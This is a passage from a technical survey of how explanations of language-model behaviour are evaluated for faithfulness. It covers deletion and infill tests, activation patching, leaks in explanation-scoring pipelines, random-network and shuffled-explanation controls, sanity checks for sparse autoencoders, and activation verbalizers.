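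DeYoung and colleagues included a random ranking of words for this reason. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, ranking words by the model's attention weights gave a comprehensiveness of 0.105, against 0.081 for a random ranking. LIME, which fits a simple model to the target model's answers on many altered copies of the input, scored 0.437, though the test favors LIME because it alters the input in the same way LIME does. On a task about clinical trials, attention agreed with the passages that people had marked as evidence far better than a random ranking did (0.506 against 0.014). Yet deleting the high-attention words changed the answer no more than deleting random ones. The model was poor at that task, so this is an extreme case, but it shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

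The same tests work on explanations written by a language model. Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Explainers*, gave GPT-4 sixteen slightly altered inputs with another model's outputs, and asked which features drove the output. They then perturbed the features GPT-4 had named, and separately those it hadn't, and measured how much the other model's prediction changed. GPT-4 did about as well as established methods, some of which had access to the other model's internals.

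Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can contradict each other. Suppose a model gives the review "a gorgeous film, not dull" a 0.90 probability of being positive (an invented but realistic figure), and one explanation cites "gorgeous" while another cites "not".

| Cited word | Without it | Comprehensiveness | Alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gorgeous" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| "not" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

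"Not" scores better as an explanation on comprehensiveness, and "gorgeous" scores better on sufficiency. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, *infidelity*, can rank explanations in opposite orders like this. Infidelity compares the change in output that the explanation predicts with the change that occurs. In their view, none of the measures is simply mistaken. The phrase "accurately reflects the model's behaviour" does not specify which changes to the input count or what the model should do in response, so anyone who reports one of these numbers has to justify those choices.

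### Text the model never trained on

The main objection to all deletion tests is that deletion produces strange text. A model trained on whole film reviews may behave erratically on a fragment like "gorgeous seductive". The fall in probability might then come from the strangeness of the input rather than the loss of the cited words.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be in image classifiers. Their classifier was 76.68% accurate on ordinary photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a new classifier trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had survived the deletion, but the original classifier couldn't use it.

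Their remedy, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), deletes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest from both the training and test images, then trains a new model from scratch. If the method ranks pixels well, the new model should be much less accurate. The basic methods they tested did no better than a random choice of pixels, and only certain ways of averaging many noisy estimates did clearly better.

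ROAR was influential but is a poor fit for language models. Hooker and colleagues trained five models for each combination of method and amount deleted, which is impractical with a large language model. They also acknowledged that the retrained model is not the one being explained. If two features carry the same information and one is deleted, the new model can use the other, and accuracy will not fall even if the original model relied on the deleted one. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that processing an explanation's map of important pixels often improved its ROAR score, although the processing used neither the model nor the data and so could not add information about the model. They traced the improvement to a bias in ROAR in favour of blurry maps.

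Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs restating. For one fixed model, removing the words clearly caused the fall in confidence, since the researcher changed nothing else. The problem is in interpreting the result, because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model *learned* to treat as evidence. Suppose someone trains a model to classify single words as positive or negative, then tests it by replacing the word with a blank token that never appeared in training. The model's response to the blank depends on whatever starting weights and training settings it happened to have, and so does any importance score calculated from that response.

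Their solution is to train the target model on damaged inputs from the start, adding to each batch a copy of every example with most of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. Unlike ROAR, this method can test a single explanation of a single model. But only someone who can train the model can use it, and it doesn't help with a model already in use.

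### Several ways to delete, and a random baseline for each

For a model that nobody can retrain, the practical course is to delete words in more than one way and compare the cited words with random ones each time. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, built a procedure around this idea. They keep the words that the explanation ranks in the top 20% and either delete the rest or replace them with words drawn from other examples, an operation they call retrieval infill. Infill preserves the length of the text, and a filter removes replacement words that would give away the answer. They then measure how much of the prediction survives:

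$$\text{retention} = \frac{p(\text{cited words kept}) - p(\text{empty input})}{p(x) - p(\text{empty input})}$$

In their illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a probability of 0.78 of being positive, and gives an empty review 0.50. With only "gorgeous seductive" left the probability is 0.72, so retention is 0.22/0.28 = 0.79. To see whether that is good, they repeat the calculation for 50 random sets of the same number of words. The *win rate* is the share of random sets that the cited words beat, and the significance test is

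$$p\text{-value} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random sets that do at least as well}}{50 + 1}$$

If the cited words beat 46 of the 50 sets, the win rate is 92% and the p-value is 5/51, or about 0.10. With infill, retention drops to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%, while the p-value rises to 0.33. (The example is schematic, since five words have only ten possible pairs.) Even a 92% win rate is therefore weak evidence about a single review. Basu and Chakraborty report win rates averaged over 500 examples. Chance is 50%, and they count anything above 60% as faithful.

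They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks. A selection of the results shows how much the method of deletion can matter:

| Target model, task and source of the explanation | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence inference, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, sentence inference, gradients | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence inference, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
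| Llama 3.2, long film reviews, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |

The top row shows the largest disagreement, 44 percentage points. Deletion alone would suggest that attention explains Llama 3.2 slightly better than gradients do, while infill alone would suggest that attention is worse than random. Such a large gap is not typical, and on the short texts the median was under 2 points. In 5 of the 28 comparisons on those texts, switching between deletion and infill moved the win rate across 55%, the line below which Basu and Chakraborty see no positive evidence of faithfulness. But nobody can know in advance where the two methods will disagree badly. The choice of replacement can make an even larger difference. In a small test on GPT-2, attention had a win rate of 59.8% with deletion and 12.9% when a special mask token replaced the missing words.

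In 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method, the cited words also did worse than random ones under deletion. Several of these win rates were close to chance (one was 49.6%), but others were much lower, down to 29.5%. This usually happened because gradients ranked function words such as "a" highest. Without a random baseline, these explanations could have passed, since removing almost anything lowers the probability. Basu and Chakraborty also compared their verdicts with raw ERASER-style scores on step-by-step reasoning by larger models. The two differed in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those the raw score was favourable but the win rate was not.

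Agreement between deletion and infill is better evidence than either alone, but it is not proof. Infill can leave behind words that still carry some signal, and both operations produce text that no one would write. The results also cover only the relation between input words and answers, not what happens inside the model.

### Knock-out and patching

To find out what happens between input and output, researchers intervene on activations. The simplest intervention is a *knock-out*, which sets a unit to zero or to its average value and lets the rest of the target model run as usual. If an explanation implies that the model depends on the unit to recognise legal language, then knocking it out should damage the model's handling of legal text more than of recipes, and more than knocking out a random unit would.

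In *patching*, the researcher runs the model on a source prompt, records a unit's activation, then runs the model on a different prompt with the recorded value in place of the unit's own. A knock-out shows only that the model needs something from the unit, whereas a successful patch shows which information the unit carries. Suppose a neuron holds the year in "The year after 2023 is". If the researcher replaces its activation with the one recorded from "The year after 2000 is", the model should answer 2001. Researchers also *steer* a model by adding to a unit's activation, as Tan and colleagues did.

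Knocking out an SAE feature involves encoding the activation into features, setting one of them to zero and decoding the result. The decoded activation differs from the original even without an edit, so comparing the edited run with the untouched model would count the SAE's reconstruction error as an effect of the feature. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore compares each edited run with a run that encodes and decodes without any edit.

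The objection that test inputs can be unnatural also applies to activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention, including patching, often push a model into internal states that it does not reach on real text. Some published experiments multiplied a feature's value by as much as 15. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews two further problems. Patching a direction in activation space can change the answer through a normally dormant pathway, though researchers dispute how common this is. Later layers also sometimes compensate when a unit is knocked out, so a unit that normally matters can appear unimportant.

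### A test of OpenAI's neuron explanations

Huang and colleagues used both observation and intervention to test the explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons that OpenAI generated with GPT-4 in 2023. They started with observation, using 300 neurons drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8. They took each explanation to mean that the neuron is active on all text that fits the description and on no other text.

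For each neuron, Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether that text fitted the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

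Average precision was 0.64, so about a third of the text that fitted an explanation did not activate the neuron. Recall was 0.50, so half of the text that activated the neuron did not fit the explanation. The F1 score, their harmonic mean, was 0.56. Pairing explanations with random neurons gave an F1 of zero, so the explanations do contain information about their neurons. But these were the top 0.6% of OpenAI's explanations by simulation score. Within this group, simulation score did not predict F1 (the correlation was −0.1), although a correlation is harder to detect in a sample that contains only high scores.

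The simulation score did not reflect these errors because OpenAI computed it on ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron is active only on "2000". The score can reflect this error only if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five does is about 0.5%. Huang and colleagues' sentences would test "2001" directly.

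The intervention test used patching. They picked common concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations) that together cover about 80,000 of the explanations, and wrote two tasks for each concept that GPT-2 XL performs perfectly. For locations, one task was to complete "The capital of Canada is". They patched neurons from one prompt into another and measured

$$\text{interchange intervention accuracy} = \frac{\text{patched runs that behave as the source prompt implies}}{\text{all patched runs}}$$

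They ranked the neurons in a layer by how confidently GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept, then patched the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, up to all of them. For comparison, they patched neurons in random order and in order of how closely each neuron's activity followed the concept on the task's own prompts.

On most tasks, including editing the model's stored information about locations, choosing neurons by their explanations worked no better than choosing at random. The explanations beat random choice only for numbers, where they still did far worse than the ranking by activity. Huang and colleagues also found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

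This result is serious, but it doesn't show that the explanations are false. Patching all the neurons in a layer did change the answers, at least in the first layer, so the information was there but spread over hundreds of neurons. A neuron that contributes 1% of the model's handling of numbers will fail the test on its own, even if "numbers" correctly describes when it is active. The ranking by activity did well, which shows that correlation can be a useful guide to cause when measured on the right text. However, the ranking had the advantage of using the test prompts, which GPT-4 did not use. The experiment also covers only one small model and an explanation method from 2023.

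### Describing a unit by its effect

Explanations written from activating text may leave out what a unit does. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of writing them from the unit's effects instead. The first multiplies the unit's direction by the matrix that the target model uses to turn its last activation into scores for every possible next token, which gives the tokens that the unit promotes or suppresses most. This takes only one matrix multiplication and no text. The second amplifies the unit on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini then turned the list of tokens into a description.

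In one of their examples, a feature was active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it made the model write about war. Neither observation fully describes the feature, but together they suggest that it promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions of a model's units on both inputs and outputs. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. This test is lenient because any difference in the right direction is enough. For the output test, they steered the target model with the unit and with two random units, and a judge picked which of the three sets of text matched the description. They chose steering strengths that shifted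 the model's predictions equally for all three units, so that the judge could not simply choose the most distorted text.

Descriptions did better on the test that matched the evidence they were written from. On the output test, for SAE features in Gemma 2's main stream of activations, the judge picked correctly 49% of the time with descriptions written from activating text and 55% to 57% with descriptions written from effects, compared with 33% for guessing. The order was reversed on the input test, often by a wide margin. For neurons in Llama 3.1, descriptions from activating text passed 86% of the time and those from effects 71% to 74%. Descriptions that used both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests. Their output score was still only around 60% for the Gemma features, so even a combined description often fails to identify what amplifying a feature does.

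*SAEExplainer* (2026) also uses a two-sided test, with nearly the same pair of scores, for a model trained to write feature descriptions. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses the intervention itself to produce the explanation. It adds a feature to the activations of a model that can process images, gives the model a blank white picture and asks for a description. Since the picture is blank, whatever the model describes should come from the feature. The description reflects the feature's effect at a strength the researchers chose, which a real image might never produce.

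### Faithful to which interventions, and how closely?

These experiments can give opposite verdicts on the same explanation, which makes "faithful" incomplete as a description. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness relative to a family of interventions $\mathcal{I}$ and a tolerance $\xi$. The explanation must satisfy two conditions. *Agreement* means that for every intervention in the family, the change in output that the explanation predicts is close to the change that occurs:

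$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \le \xi$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's raw score for the answer before it becomes a probability, $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in that score, and $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ is the predicted change. *Validity* means that the model's training covered the states the interventions create. For example, blanking out a word is valid if the model trained on text with blanks.

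The same explanation of the same model can be judged faithful or unfaithful depending on the family of input changes tested and the tolerance for error. Suppose a review contains "gorgeous" and "superb", and either word is enough to make it positive. Blanking either word alone lowers the raw score by 0.2, and blanking both lowers it by 3.0. An explanation that gives each word an importance of 0.2 predicts the effect of each single blanking exactly, but it predicts a fall of 0.4 for the pair, an error of 2.6. With a tolerance of 0.5, the explanation is faithful if the family contains only single words and unfaithful if it contains pairs. With a tolerance of 3, it is faithful in both cases.

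Published results also depend on the intervention used, though papers usually don't say so. The finding that attention explains Llama 3.2 well on sentence inference holds for deletion but not for infill. Huang and colleagues' negative result holds for patches on their tasks, and the explanations they tested might do better under another intervention. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation should determine such choices, using the example of the notices that US lenders must send to people they refuse credit. The legal setting justified some of the choices in one bank's procedure but left others open.

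Most deletion tests on ordinary language models fail the validity condition. Madsen and colleagues can meet it because they trained their own model, Steerling-8B, to fill in blanked-out words. When they intervene on a model's internals, they accept only edits that stay within the range of values observed in real use, which would rule out multiplying a feature by 15.

Checking whether an explanation agrees with the observed change also requires a number to compare with that change, and a description such as "active on legal terms" does not provide one. Madsen and colleagues treat whether the wording is accurate as a separate question, which they call *semantic* faithfulness. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" also encodes gender, so the label may mislead readers even if the variable's importance score correctly predicts the effect of every edit.

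Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, propose replacing the many separate perturbation tests with a single criterion, Generalised Explanation Faithfulness. They have applied it to language models as explainers and to SAEs, among other methods. Their evaluator needs no tolerance threshold, but it still relies on perturbations that someone has to choose.

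### When the prose matches the data but not the model

Language models also explain the output of other interpretability tools in prose, which can introduce further errors. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a tool that analyses OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and draws the results as heatmaps and diagrams. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, explains them in plain language.

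To check Qwen's text, Eidt and Feldhus had the model extract its factual statements, such as "Layer 12 had the highest activation", and a program compared them with the data behind the picture. The share that matched ranged from 86.8% (59 of 68 statements about one kind of heatmap) to 100%. Statements about numbers are easy to verify this way. For looser statements, such as "early layers handle syntax", Qwen had to judge whether they were consistent with the data, under rules meant to stop it from simply agreeing with itself.

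These percentages measure whether the prose matches the tool's data. Eidt and Feldhus ran a separate experiment to address whether the data match the target model. Their tool also traces circuits, the features and connections that seem to lead to an answer. They knocked out parts of these circuits and found that the probability of the answer changed much more than when they knocked out random features or connections. This is evidence for the circuits but not for the heatmaps. Every statement in a heatmap's description could match the heatmap even if the heatmap ranked words no better than chance.

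## Control comparisons: shuffled explanations, random networks and text-only baselines

Many of the experiments described so far used random words, random neurons or random directions as baselines. A score is evidence about an explanation only if it falls when researchers remove the thing it should depend on, and these baselines test whether it does. For example, a detection accuracy of 0.85 is not evidence for an explanation if the scorer also reaches 0.85 with an explanation of some other feature.

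The result of a shuffled control depends on which information is shuffled. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) predicted the properties of 541 everyday concepts from a language model's word vectors, using a list of properties that people had supplied. The predictions had an F1 score of 0.25, close to the 0.27 that the same procedure reached when it mapped the list onto itself. They then replaced each concept's correct category with a random one (a dog might be labelled as furniture) and left its other properties alone. The score fell only to 0.23, so the original score is very weak evidence that the vectors encode categories. The drop may be small partly because categories are only some of the properties on the list. Shuffling all the properties lowered the score to 0.10, and anyone who ran only that control would have concluded that the method was sound.

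For explanations written by language models, researchers have tried removing the explanation, the target model's training, and the access to the activation.

### Removing the explanation

The usual control gives the scorer a shuffled explanation, one that belongs to a different feature. A stricter control replaces the scorer with a fixed rule based only on how the researchers built the test items. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen tried such rules on four public pipelines.

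The main case is Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features with their explanations and scores. Chen took 500 random features of a GPT-2 SAE and the 1,001 fuzzing runs that the site had stored for them. In these runs, the incorrect marks were on arbitrary tokens in passages where the feature did not activate. The scoring language models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.838. A rule based only on the number of marks, without the explanation or the text, reached 0.969.

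The leak comes from an inconsistency in the code. In an activating passage, the program marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's peak. In a silent passage, it marks $n$ tokens, where $n$ is the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, including those below the 30% threshold, rounded up. Suppose every activating passage has two active tokens above the threshold and two below it. Each activating passage then has two marks and each silent one has four, so counting marks always distinguishes them. In the real runs, activating passages averaged 1.9 marks and silent ones 3.6.

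The counting rule has an unfair advantage because it must be given $n$. Chen therefore also tried answering yes whenever a passage had fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the run. This rule scored 0.902 on 500 fresh features, against 0.844 for the language models, in a test whose terms Chen had fixed in advance. On 27 runs from a Gemma model, the comparison was inconclusive. Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them using the site's code. The reconstruction reproduced the stored order of the passages in all 2,030 runs, which is good evidence that the marks are also right.

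There is a limit to what any such rule can achieve:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \mathrm{TV})$$

Here TV is the total variation distance between the marks on activating passages and the marks on silent ones. It is the largest gap, for any set of mark patterns, between the share of activating passages and the share of silent passages with marks in that set. If 90% of silent passages and 5% of activating passages carry exactly four marks, TV is at least 0.85, and a rule can score 0.925 or more. If both kinds draw their marks from the same distribution, TV is zero and every rule of this type scores 0.5. This suggests fixing the problem by giving each silent passage the marks of an activating one. When Chen did so, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499.

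Other pipelines leak in other ways. The current version of EleutherAI's scoring software marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every silent passage but in only 4.3% of activating passages, so a rule that uses only this token scores 0.978. Chen also examined OpenAI's simulation test on a sample of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, using a predictor that was given each passage's true average activation but no information about individual tokens. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.288 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's. A correlation pooled over all passages therefore can't show, by itself, that an explanation picks out the right tokens. The predictor is not a fair competitor, however, and an explanation that correctly names the topic of the activating passages should earn some credit for doing so.

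### A condition with two parts

Chen proposes that researchers report every score beside the best explanation-free rule on the same items, and treat the score as evidence about the explanation only when

$$\text{score}(f; e) > S_{\mathcal{G}} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{score}(f; \tilde{e}) \le S_{\mathcal{G}}$$

where $f$ is the scorer, $e$ the real explanation, $\tilde{e}$ a shuffled one, and $S_{\mathcal{G}}$ the best result from a list of rules chosen beforehand. The left-hand inequality fails if the construction of the items could account for the score. The right-hand one fails if the scorer does well without the correct explanation, for instance by guessing from the text which tokens look unusual.

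To test whether any scorer could meet this condition, Chen built cleaner items for 49 features, using 64-token windows of web text. The windows were cut at random points so that the peak could fall anywhere, and about half of them were chosen at random. A rule that always predicted a peak in the centre had a correlation of 0.003. Chen then ran simulation with Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answer options instead of writing text. Jev's correlation was 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and the real explanation did better for 46 of the 49 features. An open Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

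So these explanations carry information that the scorers use, but it is less clear how much. A predictor that knew each window's true average activation reached 0.166, and Jev's lead over it was no longer significant after Chen corrected for the number of tests in the paper.

On the original Neuronpedia passages, Jev's correlation was higher, at 0.478. But the peak is nearly always in the centre of those passages, and the rule that predicts a peak there reached 0.72, so Jev's score fails the condition. Jev was still using the explanations, because its score fell to 6% of its original value when they were shuffled. A scorer can work as intended and still fail the condition, which concerns what can be concluded from a score on a given set of items.

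When Chen equalised the number of marks, the fuzzing score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by 0.001, so its score had not depended on how many marks there were. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted correctly marked passages 24 percentage points less often when the central token had no mark. It may have relied on the position of the marks, but passages with an off-centre peak may also be harder to judge.

None of this shows that published orderings of features or SAEs are wrong. Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on the leaky and the clean items, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Equalising the marks changed the gap between two Gemma SAEs in Llama's scores by 0.004, compared with a published gap of 0.03. But this evidence is thin, covering only one pair of dictionaries and, for the ranking test, one scorer. The ranking test also flagged nothing in 200 trials when Chen planted a cue in the data. The cue had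 raised the scores without reordering the features much, so nobody knows whether the test would detect a real reordering.

### Removing the trained network

An explanation can pass the shuffling test and still reveal nothing about what the target model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Llama 3.1 70B then explained and scored 100 features from each SAE. For the largest model, the fuzzing curves for the trained and random versions overlapped.

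A further control shows that these scores depend on each word being represented consistently. When Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, even for repeats of the same word, scores fell close to chance. A network with random weights still turns "papers" into a similar activation wherever the word occurs, so an SAE can find a feature for "papers" and an explainer can describe it. Other features in the random networks were active on "trainers", "small" and "tasks".

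An explanation like "the word 'papers'" would be true of such a feature, and a scorer that gives it a high mark has made no mistake. The experiment therefore does not discredit fuzzing as a test of whether an explanation says when a feature is active. What it undermines is the further inference, common in papers about SAEs, that a high average score means the SAE has uncovered something the model learned. (Some explanations of random features were simply bad. One feature was active on "Stark", as in Tony Stark and Starkville, and the explainer described it as nouns for entities that have authority over something.)

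Heap and colleagues also found a measure that does separate the two kinds of network. For each feature they took the share $p_i$ of its total activation that fell on each distinct token $i$, and computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

A feature active only on "papers" has an entropy of zero, and one equally active on eight words has an entropy of $\log 8$. In trained models entropy rose from layer to layer, while in random ones it generally stayed lower. The trained model also had features with both high entropy and a high score, meaning that a single explanation covers a feature's responses to many different words. Such features are hard to get from a network that merely passes words along. Averaging over all features hides them among the single-word ones.

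Random networks do not always match trained ones. In the smallest Pythia models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which explanation scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and other work in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that language is a special case because rare words already correspond to meanings before the network processes them. A useful chess concept such as a fork doesn't correspond to a rare symbol, so a random network lacks this advantage.

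### Randomising part of the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the target model intact and randomised part of the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder determines the direction each active feature adds to the rebuilt activation. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, the decoder's directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

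They report that these baselines match fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90, measured by detection), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing test picks the single feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and checks how well it classifies new ones. The editing test copies feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken in Paris. The table gives their results for one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs.

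| What stays random | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder, loosely | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder, fully | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing result is the easiest to explain. The SAE has 73,728 features, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that with so many, some will track almost any concept by chance.

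"Match" overstates how well the baselines do on the rest. The headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline in the table performs comparably to the fully trained SAE on all of them. Across all the models and layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

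The interpretability result also depends on which part of the SAE is random. A detection score tests whether the explanation predicts when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. The loosely constrained version, whose encoder was trained without constraint, came close to the trained SAE on this measure. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

The loose constraint also allows more alignment with meaningful directions than it might seem to. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a meaningful direction perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a direction constrained this way has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given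 true feature, but these tests may require only partial alignment.

The experiment still supports requiring a new SAE design to beat partly random versions of itself by a wide margin before anyone credits it with finding real features. Korznikov and colleagues describe the result as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict against SAEs.

### The dead-salmon argument

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats results like these as a statistical problem that affects the entire field. The elementary mistake in the brain-scan study behind the title was that the standard analysis did not correct for the number of brain regions it tested. Testing thousands of regions at the 5% level will flag about one in twenty even if there is nothing to find.

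Such a correction is enough when the false finding is pure noise. Interpretability has a harder version of the problem, in which the effect is real and large but a random network shows it as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes to compare the finding with an explicit alternative. The researcher applies the method to the target model and records some measure of success $T_{\text{obs}}$, then applies it to $B$ randomised versions of the model and records each $T_{\text{null}}^{(b)}$:

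$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_{\text{null}}^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

This has the same form as the p-value that Basu and Chakraborty calculate with random sets of words. With 20 randomised models, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the test need not take much computation.

The paper demonstrates this with probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Probes on the language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than chance at every layer, but at no layer significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random networks only in the middle layers.

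In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The word vectors accounted for about 45% of the variance before any layer had processed them. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. Trained layers did better than random ones, clearly so by the end of the model, so training does add some information about geography. But if the probes had been compared only with guessing, the layers would have seemed to add information that was already in the word vectors.

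The choice of control determines what the comparison tests. Randomising all the weights tests whether training matters at all. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomising the layers, as in the geography experiment, tests what the layers add. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe is flexible enough to fit anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that beating a random network is a low bar. It also notes that several incompatible explanations may fit the trained network equally well. Statisticians call this problem *non-identifiability*, and no comparison of this kind can solve it.

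Its example is a tiny network with a yes-or-no input and two internal nodes, A and B. Each node copies the input, and the output is yes if either node is yes. The explanation "A carries the signal" predicts every output correctly, even with B knocked out. "B carries the signal" does equally well with A knocked out. The two explanations are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity can't decide between them. Forcing A to yes when the input is no makes the output yes, which contradicts "B carries the signal". Forcing B to yes refutes the other explanation in the same way. Only an explanation that includes both nodes predicts both results. The right intervention is obvious in this network, but finding it in a large one is an open problem.

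### Removing access to the activation

A verbalizer describes an activation in words or answers questions about it. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ask whether verbalizers provide *privileged* information, which they define as information that can be obtained from the target model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

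One study tested two methods, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). Patchscopes inserts the activation of a single token into a language model while that model processes a question, and it needs no extra training when the activation comes from the same model. LIT trains a language model to answer questions about the activations of a whole text. As a control, the study gave the same language model the original text and the question, without the activations.

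Earlier work on verbalizers used the same benchmark, which consists of six sets of factual questions. For example, the target model processes a text that mentions a country, and the verbalizer has to name that country's currency. The table shows average accuracy over the six sets when the target and the verbalizer are the same model.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
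| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

With Llama, the text-only control beat LIT on currencies (0.82 against 0.79) and on the countries that foods come from (0.58 against 0.45), and matched it on which company makes a product. LIT was significantly better on which sport an athlete plays (0.84 against 0.76) and in which position (0.66 against 0.59). So the benchmark is somewhat sensitive to what the activations add, but a verbalizer can score well overall without supplying any privileged information.

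The verbalizer, unlike the control, never sees the text. To address this difference, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations at layer 15, and an ordinary Llama model then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. Its accuracy also averaged 0.64. The activations evidently preserve enough of the text for a verbalizer to recover it and then answer from its own general knowledge. Verbalizers may not work that way, but their accuracy on this benchmark can't rule it out.

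### When the two models know different facts

A better test needs questions that the target model can answer and the verbalizer cannot. Li and colleagues invented a set of people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They trained the target model on biographies of these people and interviews with them, but gave the verbalizer no such training. There were three versions of the data:

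- In the plain version, the attributes fit the stereotypes that go with a person's name. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, and the text-only control 36%.
- In the shuffled version, the attributes are real countries, foods and so on, assigned to people regardless of their names. LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%, against 2% for the control.
- In the fantasy version, both the people and the attributes are made up. Neither LIT nor Patchscopes gave any correct answers.

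The shuffled version suggests that LIT's answers were largely guesses based on names. When the target model had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizer's answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the shuffled ones. Without this comparison, the 72% would look like proof that LIT reads what the target model has learned.

The zero in the fantasy version is less informative than it looks, because a correct answer would have required the verbalizer to produce made-up words absent from its training data. Li and colleagues therefore trained the verbalizer on the fantasy facts as well, using a larger set of 200 people and at most ten possible answers to each question. Averaged over the six questions, accuracy was 24% for LIT and 35% for Patchscopes. They then swapped in a target model that had never learned the facts. A verbalizer that drew its answers from the target should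 have done much worse, but LIT scored 27% and Patchscopes 37%.

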